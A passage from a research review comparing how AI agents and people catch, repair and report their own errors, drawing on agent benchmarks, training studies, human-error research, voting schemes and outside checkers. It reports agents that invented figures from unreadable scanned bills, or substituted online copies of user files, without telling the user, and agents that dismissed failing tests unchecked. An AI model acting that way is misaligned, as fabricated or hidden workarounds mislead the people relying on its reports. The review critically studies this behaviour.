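|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 27 | 47 | 15 | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20 | 23 | 43 | 15 | 38% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25 | 22 | 37 | 16 | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21 | 27 | 35 | 17 | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25 | 28 | 30 | 17 | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32 | 25 | 19 | 24 | 57% |
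| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 | 30 | 9 | 20 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 21 | 8 | 21 | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 25 | 7 | 22 | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 26 | 6 | 19 | 79% |

The four strongest agents missed about three times as many errors as they exposed but failed to repair. For five of the six Qwen models, errors they exposed but didn't repair outnumbered missed ones or nearly did, by a wide margin for the weakest.

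The calculation is too pessimistic about missed errors, however, because it covers only the first round of checks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right at first or repaired an exposed error in about 60 of 100 runs, but it succeeded in 77. It apparently went on to fix more than half of the 30 errors that its first checks had missed. Starting from the actual success rates changes the comparison:

| Agents | Actual success | If the first checks exposed every error | If agents repaired every exposed error |
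|---|---|---|---|
| Four strongest | 78% | 85% | 86% |
| Six Qwen models | 44% | 48% | 79% |

Perfect detection and perfect repair would help the strongest agents about equally, while the Qwen models would gain far more from better repair. Both tables are calculated from published averages, and nobody has tested the results experimentally. The calculations assume that agents would repair the errors they now miss as often as those they already detect, and that they never spoil a correct candidate. If missed errors are subtler and harder to repair, perfect detection would improve results less than the table suggests.

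The data also help to separate *e*, the chance that an agent makes an error, from *u*, the chance that it leaves the error unrepaired. The Qwen models failed 2.6 times as often as the four strongest agents. They produced 1.4 times as many wrong candidates and left 1.8 times as large a share of them wrong at the end. More of the gap between weaker and stronger agents therefore arose after they produced a candidate than before, although part of the 1.8 comes from Qwen runs that never produced one.

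### Why stronger agents expose fewer of their errors

The strongest agents exposed 49% to 58% of their errors in the first round of checks, while the Qwen models exposed 63% to 72%. Across the ten agents, those that exposed a larger share in the first round tended to have lower final success (correlation −0.92).

This probably doesn't mean that stronger agents are worse at checking. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge each other's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. If the same is true of agents, the stronger ones fix the obvious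 errors before they have a candidate solution, leaving errors that are harder to find.

Zhou and colleagues also found that models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers. One reason is that a judge often works out its own answer and compares it with the one it was given. On the hardest problems, judges had made a mistake in their own solution in 39% of the cases where they rejected a right answer. The models in this study are old and had no tools, but an agent that writes a test also has to work out what the result should be.

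### Why checking takes some of the same skills as doing the work

An agent that has misread a requirement can easily write a test that repeats the misreading. In the invoice case, the agent could check that the bank transfer will arrive on 30 April, and the check would pass.

Coding agents often write code that passes their own tests but is still wrong. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code, and graded every stage with hidden tests. When an agent's own last test passed, the new behaviour was right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% over all stages, so a passing test was almost no evidence that the new behaviour was right.

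Even when an agent's tests addressed every requirement, it got the stage right only 54.9% of the time. The researchers examined 60 cases in which such tests had passed but the hidden tests failed. In 46 of them, the specifications stated or implied the correct behaviour, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code. The agents had the information but misunderstood or overlooked part of it, which is a failure of generation quality.

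Writing a valid test is hard even without this problem. *REAgent* (2026) counted a test for a reported bug as correct if it failed on the faulty code, passed once the bug was fixed, and did not break on behaviour that should stay the same. When models were simply told to write tests, 13% of the tests were correct on average. The paper's proposed method raised this to between 23% and 46%, so most tests were still wrong in every setting.

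Models check work poorly even when checking is their only task. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten models to judge finished code. Each wrong version was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request, so the difficulty of the request could not help identify the wrong version. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven of them accepted at least 77% of the wrong versions, and the three stricter ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The models had no other task to complete, so a tendency to rush to finish one can't explain the result. They lacked either the skill to find the errors or enough information about what the code was supposed to do.

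### Whether agents should check more

Deciding how much to check is a matter of judgment, and an agent that stops too early could in principle improve just by testing more. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, tried this with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files on 500 software tasks:

| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
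|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 had written test files in only 2% of tasks. With the new prompt, it wrote them in nearly all of the rest but solved no more tasks overall. The two models that wrote fewer tests solved slightly fewer tasks but used a third to a half fewer input tokens. The experiment suggests that extra tests of the usual quality add little. It does not show that checking is useless, because all four agents could still run a project's existing tests or try out their code directly.

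Telling an agent to check its work again may not improve the result. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent reviewed its work repeatedly, but 78% to 85% of the reviews led to no change in the code. The agent solved 184 of 500 tasks this way, compared with 189 for a single-attempt procedure.

### Knowing what a check is for

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) provides the clearest case of agents having the skill to check but not using it. In this study, agents wrote programs that then ran on their own, playing simple video games, managing computer servers or compiling reports. The agents were also supposed to write checks that would raise an alarm if something the program relied on had changed.

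The researchers then changed the environment, such as by altering what an action did, and kept the cases in which a program's performance fell by more than half. Checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed 52% to 89% of these failures in four of five kinds of task. In the fifth, a survival game, they caught all eight. Detection was the weak point, because Codex could repair most of the failures its checks had missed. When the researchers called it back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 161 of 169 such failures in the three kinds of task where they tested this.

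The gap nearly closed when the researchers told Codex that only a broken check would call it back. With new programs, the share of failures its checks missed fell from 69% to 6% in one of the games and from 95% to 0% on the reports. False alarms did not become much more common. Codex could already write good checks, but it had not worked out what they needed to cover.

Three open models got the same information and still missed 84% to 100% of the failures, presumably because they lacked the skill to write better checks. If so, different models missed failures for different reasons. The study provides limited evidence about ordinary mistakes because these failures came from a change in the environment after the agent had finished its work. An agent checking a fresh answer has to find an error in its own reasoning, which may be harder.

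### Acting on an exposed error

Repairing an error depends mostly on how well the agent can generate a fix, but the 49% repair rate in the study by Luo and colleagues also reflects the agent's judgment. They counted an error as exposed if a check's output showed it, whether or not the agent noticed. The agent may therefore have ignored the evidence for some of the unrepaired errors, as investigators found when reading failed runs. The published figures don't separate failed repairs from errors the agent never tried to repair.

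*FeatureArc* reports 367 stages in which the agent stopped even though its last test had failed. In 321 of them, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code it started from, but it did so in only 23. The agents were sometimes right to dismiss a failure, since 45% of all stages that ended on a failed test were correct. But they showed poor judgment in skipping an easy check that would often have settled the question.

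Agents were even less likely to notice errors from earlier stages, missing them in 95% of the stages that followed a failed one. They noticed the earlier error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, which again suggests that agents are worse at detecting errors than at repairing them. But the errors they noticed were probably the more obvious ones, so agents might repair a smaller share of the rest if they noticed them.

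An agent also has to know when to leave its work alone. Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to stop GPT-3.5 from revising anything that was already right. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, but fell to 74.7% when it had to decide for itself whether to revise. Revision could only help in the first condition, but the comparison shows that GPT-3.5 could fix some of its errors and lost the benefit by changing right answers to wrong ones.

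Recent agents seem to have largely overcome that weakness. After the training described below, the models in the study by Luo and colleagues replaced a correct candidate answer with a wrong final answer in fewer than 2% of runs.

### Training agents to check and repair

If checking and repair are separate skills from producing a first answer, it should be possible to teach them separately. Luo and colleagues tried this with three Qwen3.5 models. Each model worked on a task until it had a candidate. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then took over, checked the candidate and repaired any errors. The researchers kept the runs that ended in success and trained the Qwen model to imitate only the part that GLM-5.2 had contributed. For comparison, they trained other copies on complete runs by GLM-5.2 on the same tasks. These are the success rates on TerminalBench 2.1:

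| Model | Before training | Trained on complete runs | Trained on checking and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

Training models on checking and repair raised their success rates by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points, more than training on complete runs did. Seeing repairs of their own kind of mistake apparently helped. When GLM-5.2 produced the candidate solutions as well as the checks and repairs, the smallest model succeeded on 29.2% of the same set of tasks instead of 33.3%, although it was still trained only on the checks and repairs.

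The training also improved the agent's first answers. On average, better first answers accounted for 5.5 points of the improvement, and what happened afterwards accounted for 7.2. The first answers may have improved because the agent had learned what goes wrong and avoided some errors while writing, or because it had picked up general skills from the stronger model. Either way, the experiment can't isolate judgment, and the 7.2-point gain also combines better detection of errors with better repair.

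Mohsin and colleagues rewarded checking more directly. Their coding agent wrote a repair and a test for each software task. It earned most of its reward for a correct repair and some for a test that rejected repairs known to be wrong. Together with an earlier round of training on recorded runs, this raised the success rate on 270 tasks from 31.9% to 43.0%. On a fixed set of repairs, the agent's tests rejected 87.4% of the wrong ones, up from 73.0% before the rewards, and also accepted more of the right ones. Rewarding only correct repairs also made the agent better at checking, but by only about a third as much.

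The agent also made eight attempts at each task and used its tests to choose among them. Before training, it produced at least one correct repair for 46.7% of tasks and chose a correct one in 72% of those cases. After training, these figures rose to 60.7% and 83%. Its final success rate rose from 33.5% to 50.5%. By a simple calculation, about two thirds of that gain came from producing more correct repairs and one third from choosing better among them.

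## How well people judge, ask and check in their own work

Agents miss many of their own errors and overestimate their chances of success. These weaknesses can explain why agents are less reliable than people only if people do better. Psychologists have measured how well people check their work and judge their chances, and have some evidence on when people ask for help. They have found that people have weaknesses in these areas too.

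### How often people make errors

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports that people usually get 1% to 5% of actions wrong when they write, calculate or program. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets alone and made errors in 3.9% of cells.

In a spreadsheet where each cell depends on the one before, errors compound as they do over an agent's steps. At an error rate of 3.9% per cell, a chain of 17 cells would be right about half the time, and a chain of 100 cells 2% of the time. Inspectors who spent days on each of 85 spreadsheets in real use found errors in 94% of them.

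Experience helps only moderately. In an experiment described in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), business students with at least 250 hours of practice made errors in 1.1% of cells, compared with 2.2% for undergraduates. The difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because only 17 experienced students took part, but Panko cites other studies in which novices also made about twice as many errors as experienced people.

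So on work like this, people don't owe their reliability to near-perfect accuracy at every step. Somebody has to catch the errors afterwards.

### How many of their own errors people notice

Zapf and colleagues (1994), in *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design*, found that people using computers at work noticed nearly all of their errors, and more than people did in laboratory experiments. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, reviewed other studies and analysed 245 incidents that airline crews had reported. The rates vary enormously:

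| Work | Errors noticed by the person who made them |
|---|---|
| Computer use at work | 96.5% |
| Database searches in an experiment | 86% |
| Statistics problems in an experiment | 69% |
| Reported airline incidents | 24% |
| Giving medication in a hospital | 0% |

Much of this variation probably comes from the stage at which researchers counted errors. In the experiments, they recorded errors as people worked, including slips that were fixed at once. The hospital study counted 93 wrong, missing or badly timed doses, so it would have left out any error that a nurse caught before giving the drug. Pilots are also less likely to report an error that they corrected before it caused a problem.

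The agents studied by Luo and colleagues exposed 61% of their wrong answers in their first round of checks. That count also began only once the agent had a complete answer, so it left out any errors the agent had fixed earlier. Comparing the 61% with the 86% for database searches therefore doesn't show that people check better.

People also notice some kinds of error more often than others. The psychologist James Reason distinguishes slips, in which a person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. He writes, in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that mistakes "can pass unnoticed for long periods". In the statistics experiment, people noticed 87% of errors in carrying out a method but only 52% of errors in choosing one.

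SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in an aviation safety reference, gives rough averages that also cover correction:

| Kind of error | Noticed | Noticed and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse in a routine action | 86% | 70% |
| Wrong rule for a familiar problem | 73% | 50% |
| Wrong reasoning about a new problem | 70% | 25% |

By these figures, people correct about four in five of the routine errors they notice, but only about one in three of the errors they notice when solving new problems. Agents repaired about half of the errors their checks exposed. The tasks differ too much to rank people against agents, but people, like agents, evidently find it easier to notice errors than to correct them.

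In the invoice case, a clerk who misread the contract would also have had trouble noticing the mistake, because each later step would have gone as expected until the confirmation page appeared.

### How people notice errors

People working alone seldom find errors by deliberately looking for them. In the statistics experiment, they noticed 64% of their execution errors through a sudden realisation, 22% because a result looked odd, and only 2% through planned checks.

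*Detection of Everyday Errors* draws on a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes. According to Alexander's summary, people noticed about 40% of them from the outcome of their actions and needed someone else to point out about 16%. A diary can't include errors that nobody noticed, so the 16% figure understates how often people need help noticing their errors.

Telling people to check their work has a modest effect. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) found that people noticed 25 of their 56 errors while solving the problems. Instructions to check each substep eliminated nine errors. Similarly, when coding agents repeatedly reviewed their own work, the reviews mostly changed nothing.

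Airline crews rely more on planned checks than people solving statistics problems do. Of the 120 errors that somebody in the cockpit caught, 31% were caught through a routine check, more than through any other method. Crews' procedures tell them when to check, and their own instincts about when to do it are probably no better.

### What a second person adds

In one of Panko's experiments, individuals who inspected a spreadsheet found 63% of its errors, and teams of three found 83%. If the three members had missed errors independently, they would have found 95%. Team members therefore probably tended to miss the same errors, although discussion can also lead a team to drop a correct objection.

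The 63% is typical of people working alone. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), inspectors found 54 of 97 errors that other people had made naturally, and two checking programs were almost useless. Estimates for software inspection vary more. Panko estimates that individuals find 20% to 40% of errors and teams find 60% to 80%, while *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives 40% to 60% for individuals and 70% to 80% for groups.

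Working together from the start can help even more. In an experiment from 2000, 86% of the spreadsheets that people built alone contained an error, compared with 27% of those built by groups of three.

Finding errors also takes a lot of time. For code, Panko recommends inspecting about 100 lines an hour and stopping after roughly an hour, because people find far fewer errors when they are tired. Software companies remove about 90% of errors before delivery, but testing took 27% to 34% of all development resources in a study of 84 projects and 40% to 60% of working time in Microsoft's teams.

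Much of this protection can come from outside the crew. In the airline incidents where Alexander could tell who caught the error, air traffic control caught it in 53% of cases, the person who made it in 24% and the other crew member in 19%. A controller can see that an aircraft is at the wrong altitude without sharing the misunderstanding that put it there.

Such arrangements lower the chance that nobody steps in (*n* in the formula for the chance of failure), even if the person who made the error doesn't know anything is wrong. An agent that has to decide for itself when to involve someone needs better judgment than a pilot whom a controller is already watching.

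### How well people predict their own performance

People tend to underestimate how long their work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students close to finishing a thesis to predict when they would submit it. On average they predicted 34 days and took 55, and only 30% finished by the date they had given. The students also predicted a date assuming everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half met it.

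Students who predicted a later date still generally finished later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. If both followed bell curves, the student who predicted the later date would also finish later in about 78% of pairs.

These students' predictions were badly calibrated but distinguished fairly well between those who would finish sooner and later. For the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, the nearest equivalent is an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. The comparison is loose because the students were predicting a date rather than success, and could see how much of the thesis was left to write.

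Students in a later experiment already had relevant past experience, but they lost their optimistic bias only when researchers had them connect it with their prediction. Several language models likewise became less overconfident after seeing a record of their own successes and failures.

Overconfidence also depends on how hard the task is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that people are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones because their confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does. The coding agents had hard tasks, so people would be overconfident on them too.

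Models may be worse than people in this respect. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that three models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's does. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* reports that GPT-4 lacked the human pattern on trivia questions. All four models are old, and the studies tested them on questions rather than long tasks.

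Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks. In one study, 502 people and two chatbots predicted the results of American football games and estimated how many they would get right:

| | Games predicted correctly | Own estimate | Average gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
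| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

People look well calibrated as a group because the overconfident cancelled out the underconfident. Some of each gap between confidence and accuracy is luck, since with about 14 games a week, even somebody who knew their true chance of being right would typically be off by about 10 points. The typical person could therefore have been better calibrated, but ChatGPT could hardly have improved.

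Across the five domains that Cash and colleagues studied, people and chatbots judged their own accuracy about equally well, and both tended to be overconfident. But the chatbots did not consistently adjust their confidence after seeing how they had done.

### When people ask for help

Much less is known about asking for help. *Error handling in office work with computers* reports 1,155 errors observed among 198 clerical employees in Germany. More than 11% of the errors required support from a colleague, an advisory service, a manual or online help, so the employees presumably asked another person about a smaller share.

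These employees sought help with errors that had already happened, so the 11% can't be compared with the share of gaps that agents asked about in HiL-Bench, where they had to ask before anything went wrong. HiL-Bench has no human score.

People also don't always stop to check when they know they should. Surgical teams are supposed to take a "time-out" before an operation to confirm the patient and procedure. In *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams*, a survey of hospitals in Zhongshan, China, staff scored 76% on their knowledge of the procedure, but teams carried it out only 45% of the time. The researchers suspect that hierarchy and workflow get in the way. Time-outs were less common on late night shifts and where supervision was weak.

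A junior nurse who won't hold up a senior surgeon for a time-out, which is a required check, may not interrupt with a question either. Pilots interviewed for a study published by the ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, said that familiarity with other crew members and communication help them detect errors.

An agent has no senior colleague to fear, so its reluctance to stop may come from something else, such as training that rewards it for delivering a result.

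### Agents and people on the same office tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed direct comparison of people and agents. It covers 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or designing a logo. Three freelancers with relevant experience did each task, using whatever software they liked. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

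At a high level, the agents and the people worked in much the same way. They shared 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order. But the people used visual tools such as Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even logos.

The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88% less time. Freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while running OpenHands cost $0.94 to $2.39.

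Some agents' behavior when they got stuck is more relevant to judgment. One had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, which is trivial for a person. It couldn't extract the figures, so it made up plausible ones and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this. Another had trouble reading company reports the user had supplied, so it looked online for other copies. This might have done no harm because the reports were public, but doing the same in a task that depends on private files could introduce the wrong data.

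Both agents hid the problem instead of reporting it. The second lacked a skill it needed, but the first may have had at least part of the skill for its task. When Wang and colleagues gave it a description of how people had done the task, it viewed the bills one by one and filled in the spreadsheet correctly. This is only one example, but it suggests that the agent could read the bills and had used a poor method the first time.

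In another case, Manus couldn't navigate the folders to find the data it needed, even with a description of the human workflow. Once a person collected the files, it finished the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than the person needed alone. Asking for help when it got stuck would have been worthwhile.

The study also found that the more proficient freelancers frequently checked intermediate results, for instance by opening an image to see whether it had come out properly. Some agents did this too. But people often went back to the instructions during long tasks, and agents did not. Agents' failures on command-line tasks showed that they do ignore or forget requirements, even though they have the instructions available throughout.

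These agents date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at reading images, so the size of the gap is out of date. The people also used AI tools in about a quarter of their workflows.

A more recent comparison, *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), has a bigger problem of this kind because its human experts could use agents as assistants. On office tasks that involve many related files, the 20 experts did better than autonomous agents at every level of difficulty, and their scores barely fell on harder tasks. This is good evidence that adding a person to an agent helps, but it doesn't show how well the experts would have done alone.

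### What belongs to the setting

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, Reason argues that the situation in which an error occurs matters at least as much as the psychology behind it. It is hard to change how people think, but an organisation can make errors less likely and easier to catch.

Several of the things that make employees reliable belong to the organisation rather than the person:

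- **Memory of earlier work.** An employee who has paid the same supplier before knows when the 30 days begin. Most tests give an agent no such history.
- **Colleagues.** An employee can ask the purchasing department or overhear that a contract has changed. Many agent tests provide nobody to ask.
- **Review.** A manager or auditor may catch an error before it does any damage, whereas a test usually grades whatever the agent submits.
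- **Accountability.** A freelancer who invented the figures on a bill could lose the fee and get a bad rating. Nobody has measured how much this threat improves people's work in a comparison with agents.
- **Time.** Employees can often put a difficult job aside and come back to it, while an agent's run ends when it reaches its limit. Panko cites estimates that moderately high stress multiplies error rates by five for skilled people on tasks that require diagnosis and decisions, and by ten for novices.

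Without such support, people can do very badly. The nurses who noticed none of their 93 errors worked in a hospital that had no built-in cross-check for some of those errors. Staff copied the doctor's orders onto medication cards, and nobody compared the cards with the originals again. The investigators estimated that about 51,000 errors occurred in a year, but staff filed 36 reports.

Employers may also overestimate how reliable their staff are, because most human work has no answer key to check it against. Errors like those found in 94% of inspected spreadsheets can go unnoticed for years, whereas an agent test has an answer key and so counts every failure.

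### Which comparisons are fair

Testing an agent against an experienced employee is unfair to the agent, at least as a measure of judgment, because the employee has all this support. It is still the right comparison for a company choosing between the two as they are.

The freelancers in the study by Wang and colleagues were a fairer comparison for the agents because they were also new to the company, though they had reputations to protect. METR's testers were newcomers too, and they failed half of the tasks rated at 98 minutes. Missing colleagues and company knowledge therefore don't fully explain why the agents succeeded less often than the freelancers. It is also hard to excuse invented figures by the setting, since an agent can admit in its final message that it couldn't read a bill, even with no colleague to ask.

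No study has measured in a comparable way how well people and agents check their own work. The method that Luo and colleagues used on agents would also work for people. Wang and colleagues already record every key press and take screenshots, so a tester could find when a person first had a complete answer, grade it, and see which errors the person later noticed and fixed. To compare how well people and agents ask questions, engineers could attempt the HiL-Bench tasks with the same simulated colleague that the agents had.

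## Changing one factor at a time to see what improves

Employees usually have memory, colleagues and reviewers all at once, but engineers can give an agent rough equivalents one at a time. They can add a colleague's knowledge to the instructions, have another model review the work, or let the agent undo a bad step. They can then measure the effect of each addition by running the same tasks with and without it.

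Reading failed runs can only suggest which factors to test first. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), on agents that improve by trial and error, points out that a plausible explanation of a failed run does not establish its cause. An agent's explanation of its own success is also only a hypothesis.

### What has to stay the same

An experiment can separate the generation and judgment explanations only if it changes one factor in the formula *e* × *u* × *n* and leaves the others alone, which is hard to do.

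A checker often has information the agent lacks. Suppose an agent gets 75% of invoices right, and a reviewer with a list of the correct due dates sends back every wrong one for a second attempt. If the attempts are independent, 94% will end up right. The improvement comes from the reviewer's list, and the agent is no better at noticing its own errors.

Retrying also uses more computing, which might have helped just as much if spent on one longer attempt. A stronger model changes several factors at once, because it reads contracts better, repairs more errors and may ask better questions. Training can also change more than one factor. When Luo and colleagues trained models to check and repair answers, the models' first answers improved too.

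Chance also makes it hard to tell whether a change helped. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran each configuration of an agent five times per task. In 42% of cases, some of the five runs finished and others did not, so one successful run after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) avoids several of these problems. The researchers make a tool fail on purpose, then score separately whether the agent notices, whether it changes its next action and whether it recovers. They compare the final state with the one the same model reaches without the fault. They also measure how often two fault-free runs agree, so that they don't mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the fault.

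### Splitting a task and voting on each step

The simplest way to lower *e* without a better model is to ask the same question several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system works like this:

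1. The harness gives the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since both are signs of confused reasoning.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position to a fresh call of the model, which sees nothing of the earlier moves except the last one.

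If a single answer is right with probability *p*, all wrong answers agree with each other and the votes are independent, the chance that the right answer wins by *k* votes is:

chance of a correct step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

| Lead required (*k*) | Error per step if *p* = 99% | All 1,048,575 steps right | Error per step if *p* = 99.9% | All 1,048,575 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
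| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | practically never | 1 in 1,000 | practically never |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically never | 1 in 998,000 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | 1 in a trillion | over 99.9% |

GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong when its answers were short. Without voting, it would have made about a thousand wrong moves over the whole task. When an answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted, the system made every move correctly.

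Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its accuracy to 23%. Errors also have to be fairly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the same 10,000 random steps twice, it got no step wrong both times, but one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. In the invoice case, the harness could compare several readings of the due date, but if the clause is misleading, most votes may be for 30 April.

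Each call also has to handle only a small piece of the task. At 99% accuracy per step, the expected cost of the whole task is 2.7 times as high if each call handles 100 steps instead of one, and about 23,000 times as high if each call handles 1,000, because a longer sequence is less likely to be right from start to finish. The harness also has to detect when two answers are the same. That is easy for puzzle moves, but harder for program repairs, because two correct repairs can look very different.

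The Hanoi experiment tested only execution, because the prompt contained the strategy and the researchers had already defined the steps. Most office tasks don't come divided into steps. A more general version of the system, in which models also split up the task, gave promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

### Letting another model choose among finished runs

Voting on whole runs is rarely possible, but another model can read several runs and pick one. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model called Scout to do this, using 1,904 trajectories in which every step was labeled correct or incorrect.

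For failed runs, part of Scout's reward was the share of correct steps it approved multiplied by the share of wrong steps it flagged. If Scout approved every step, this product would be zero, whereas the average of the two shares would be one half.

The researchers had Scout and two much larger models choose from the same recorded runs:

| Who chose the run | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) |
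|---|---|---|
| Nobody (a single run by Claude Opus 4.6) | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Comparing Scout with a single run exaggerates how much its judgment adds, because Scout chose from about five runs per task on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench. In a fairer comparison, with the other selectors, it beat the better of the two Gemini models by about five tasks out of 89 on Terminal-Bench and three out of 500 on SWE-bench. It was trained on data from the same two families of tests, so it may also have learned something about the tasks themselves. On BixBench, a biology test it had not trained on, choosing among 16 runs raised success only from 50.1% to 53.2%.

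### Adding a checker to a commercial agent

An outside checker can also send work back during a run. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) measured what this contributed to Leni, an agent for office work. Dastidar's company sells Leni and so has a commercial interest in the result, although the paper also reports unfavourable runs and corrects an inflated score the company had published.

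On spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook, and a separate program recalculates every formula. A small model trained for the purpose compares the new values with the instruction. If the small model flags a problem, Claude tries to fix it, with at most two rounds of checking.

| Version | Correct, of 400 spreadsheet tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a minimal prompt | 80.25% |
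| With Leni's prompts and software | 89.75% |
| With the outside checker as well | 91.25% |

The rise from 80.25% to 89.75%, which was most of the gain, came before the outside checker was added. But the 89.75% version already included instructions for the agent to validate its own work, so better generation alone doesn't account for those 9.5 points. The 80.25% figure comes from a public leaderboard, and Dastidar did not rerun that baseline under the same conditions.

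The checker flagged only eight of 40 wrong workbooks, and Claude repaired six of them. If it had flagged all 40 and Claude had repaired the same share, 24 more tasks would have been right. Repairing all eight flagged workbooks would have added only two. Missed errors therefore limited reliability more than failed repairs did, provided the missed errors were no harder to fix.

The checker raised no false alarms on 357 correct workbooks, which matters because a checker can do more harm than good. Let *p* be the share of work that is right before the check, *c* the share of errors the checker flags, *r* the share of those that the agent repairs, *f* the share of correct work the checker flags, and *b* the share of these false alarms that lead the agent to spoil correct work. Checking helps if:

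(1 − *p*)*cr* > *pfb*

With *p* at 90% and Leni's rates, the left side is 1.5 percentage points. If the checker also flagged 5% of the correct workbooks and Claude spoiled half of those, the loss would be 2.25 points, so the company would do better without the checker.

When Claude replaced the small model as checker and judged its own workbooks, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. This fits the view that a checker needs some independence from the agent. Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs likewise cites research suggesting that a checker with the same information as the agent adds little. But the swap was a single run, and a difference of four tasks could be chance. The small model also had special training, which may entirely explain its advantage. Dastidar did not test a strong model from another company, which would have been a useful third checker.

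### A checker that reduced wrong results but not failures

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that design parts with CAD (computer-aided design) software. One version divided the work among a planner, a coder and a checker. Out of 156 parts, it reported 4 wrong ones as finished, compared with 22 for a single attempt, but it did not produce more correct parts.

| Result with planner, coder and checker | Attempts |
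|---|---|
| Correct part, reported as finished | 85 |
| Correct part, held back by the checker | 11 |
| Wrong part, held back by the checker | 3 |
| No valid part | 53 |
| Wrong part, reported as finished | 4 |

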